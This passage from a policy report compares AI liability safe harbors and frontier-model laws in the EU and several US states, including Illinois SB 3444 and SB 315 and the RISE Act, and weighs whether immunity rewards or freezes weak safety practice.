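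No agency would approve the documents. The model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", a relative test like the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. The required level would rise if leading companies wrote better model cards, but a weak card would be enough if every company's card was weak. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in a Senate committee.

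The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would shield developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through a model's autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

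The bill set few minimum requirements for the protocol. The developer had to summarize its tests, its risk thresholds and the actions it might take, but could choose all of these itself. It had to describe "whether and how" it used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could just disclose that. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. If it promised to monitor for misuse but stopped a month after release, it would keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless.

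A new model needed no documents of its own if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. Requiring comparison with an evaluated model prevented developers from using the exception for a long series of small, untested changes. But the exception depended on what the developer foresaw, and new models sometimes have abilities that nobody expected.

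A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's code provisions, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Following the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate in Europe, while in Illinois agreeing to follow it would have helped a developer avoid liability for a mass-casualty event.

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. Critics thought the bill unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It never got out of committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July.

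### Compute lines with no rebuttal

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois was the first state to also require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), which begin in 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

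A company cannot avoid these laws by showing that its model is harmless. Denying companies that option is easier to defend than it would be in Europe. The threshold is ten times higher, so fewer harmless models are covered, and the duties mostly require disclosure, so they are less of a burden when a harmless model is covered.

Models just below the threshold are a bigger problem. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall outside these definitions, and state officials have no power to designate them individually. The AI Act would cover any that exceed its lower threshold.

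Companies that cannot rebut a presumption can still lobby the legislature. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislative leaders agreed to soften it, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million before the act took effect.

### Do safe harbors improve practice or freeze it?

The table compares the main laws and bills as of December 2026.

| Law or bill | What a party must show or do | What it gains | Who checks | How it can be lost | Status |
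|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Follow the code | Easier proof of compliance | Commission | Opting out or not following it | In use |
| EU harmonized standards | Follow the standard | Presumption of compliance | Authorities | Contrary evidence, or withdrawal of the standard | Will succeed the code |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Limited task, no significant risk | Exemption from high-risk duties | Provider first, then authorities | Authority disagrees | Main duties postponed |
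| EU product liability | Injured person shows likely defect or another listed fact | Presumed defect or causation | Court | Company rebuts it | National law due 9 December 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 | Comply with specific duties | Presumption of reasonable care | Court | Contrary evidence | Repealed before taking effect |
| Texas | Discover the violation, in some cases under a recognized framework | Defense | Court | Framework out of date | In force |
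| California SB 813, 2025 version | Private certification | Defense in injury lawsuits | Approved certifier | Certifier loses approval | Enacted in 2026 after amendments |
| RISE Act | Publish and update documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | Nobody in advance | Recklessness, or a late update that causes harm | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish protocol and report | Immunity for critical harms | Nobody in advance | Recklessness or intent | Not enacted |

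Supporters argue that regulators cannot yet specify what safe development requires, so the law should reward companies for adopting the best practice available. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the Office of Senator Lummis, adds that developers currently face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. The RISE Act gives this argument some support. In return for immunity, developers would have to publish hidden system prompts and the instructions they give to human raters, which companies rarely disclose in full.

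SB 3444 would have obtained much less from developers. It treated developers as compliant if they already complied with another state's similar framework, and California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports since January 2026. OpenAI had also signed the EU code. So the bill would have rewarded the largest developers mainly for what they already had to do or had agreed to do.

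Critics reply that safe harbors lock in weak practices. That criticism fits SB 3444, under which a protocol that was adequate at release would protect the developer for as long as people used the model. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline is better, but it only keeps the documents current and does not require a safer product. The 2025 version of SB 813 addressed the problem most directly, but it relied on the attorney general to notice that a certifier's methods were obsolete. A harmonized standard can also become outdated, and the presumption continues until the Commission withdraws the standard's official reference.

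Colorado and Texas tried to avoid the problem by referring to the "latest" or "most recent" version of a framework. That keeps the law up to date, but a later version may not be stricter. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. That change would have left the defense in Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law resting partly on a framework with less guidance on discrimination, without any vote in Colorado.

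The complaint that industry writes the rules that protect it applies to some texts more than others. Federal officials write the NIST framework, and independent experts drafted the EU code. Industry engineers have a large part in writing European standards, but the Commission decides whether a standard carries the presumption. But under SB 3444, each developer would have chosen its own tests and thresholds, and under the RISE Act, developers would have been judged against each other.

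The two immunity bills offered the most protection even though they required the least checking. Like the executives whose trading plans met every visible condition, a developer could publish all the required documents and still take the risks that the law was meant to reduce. Independent audits like those SB 315 requires would make immunity easier to justify, because a court could compare the developer's documents with the auditor's findings.
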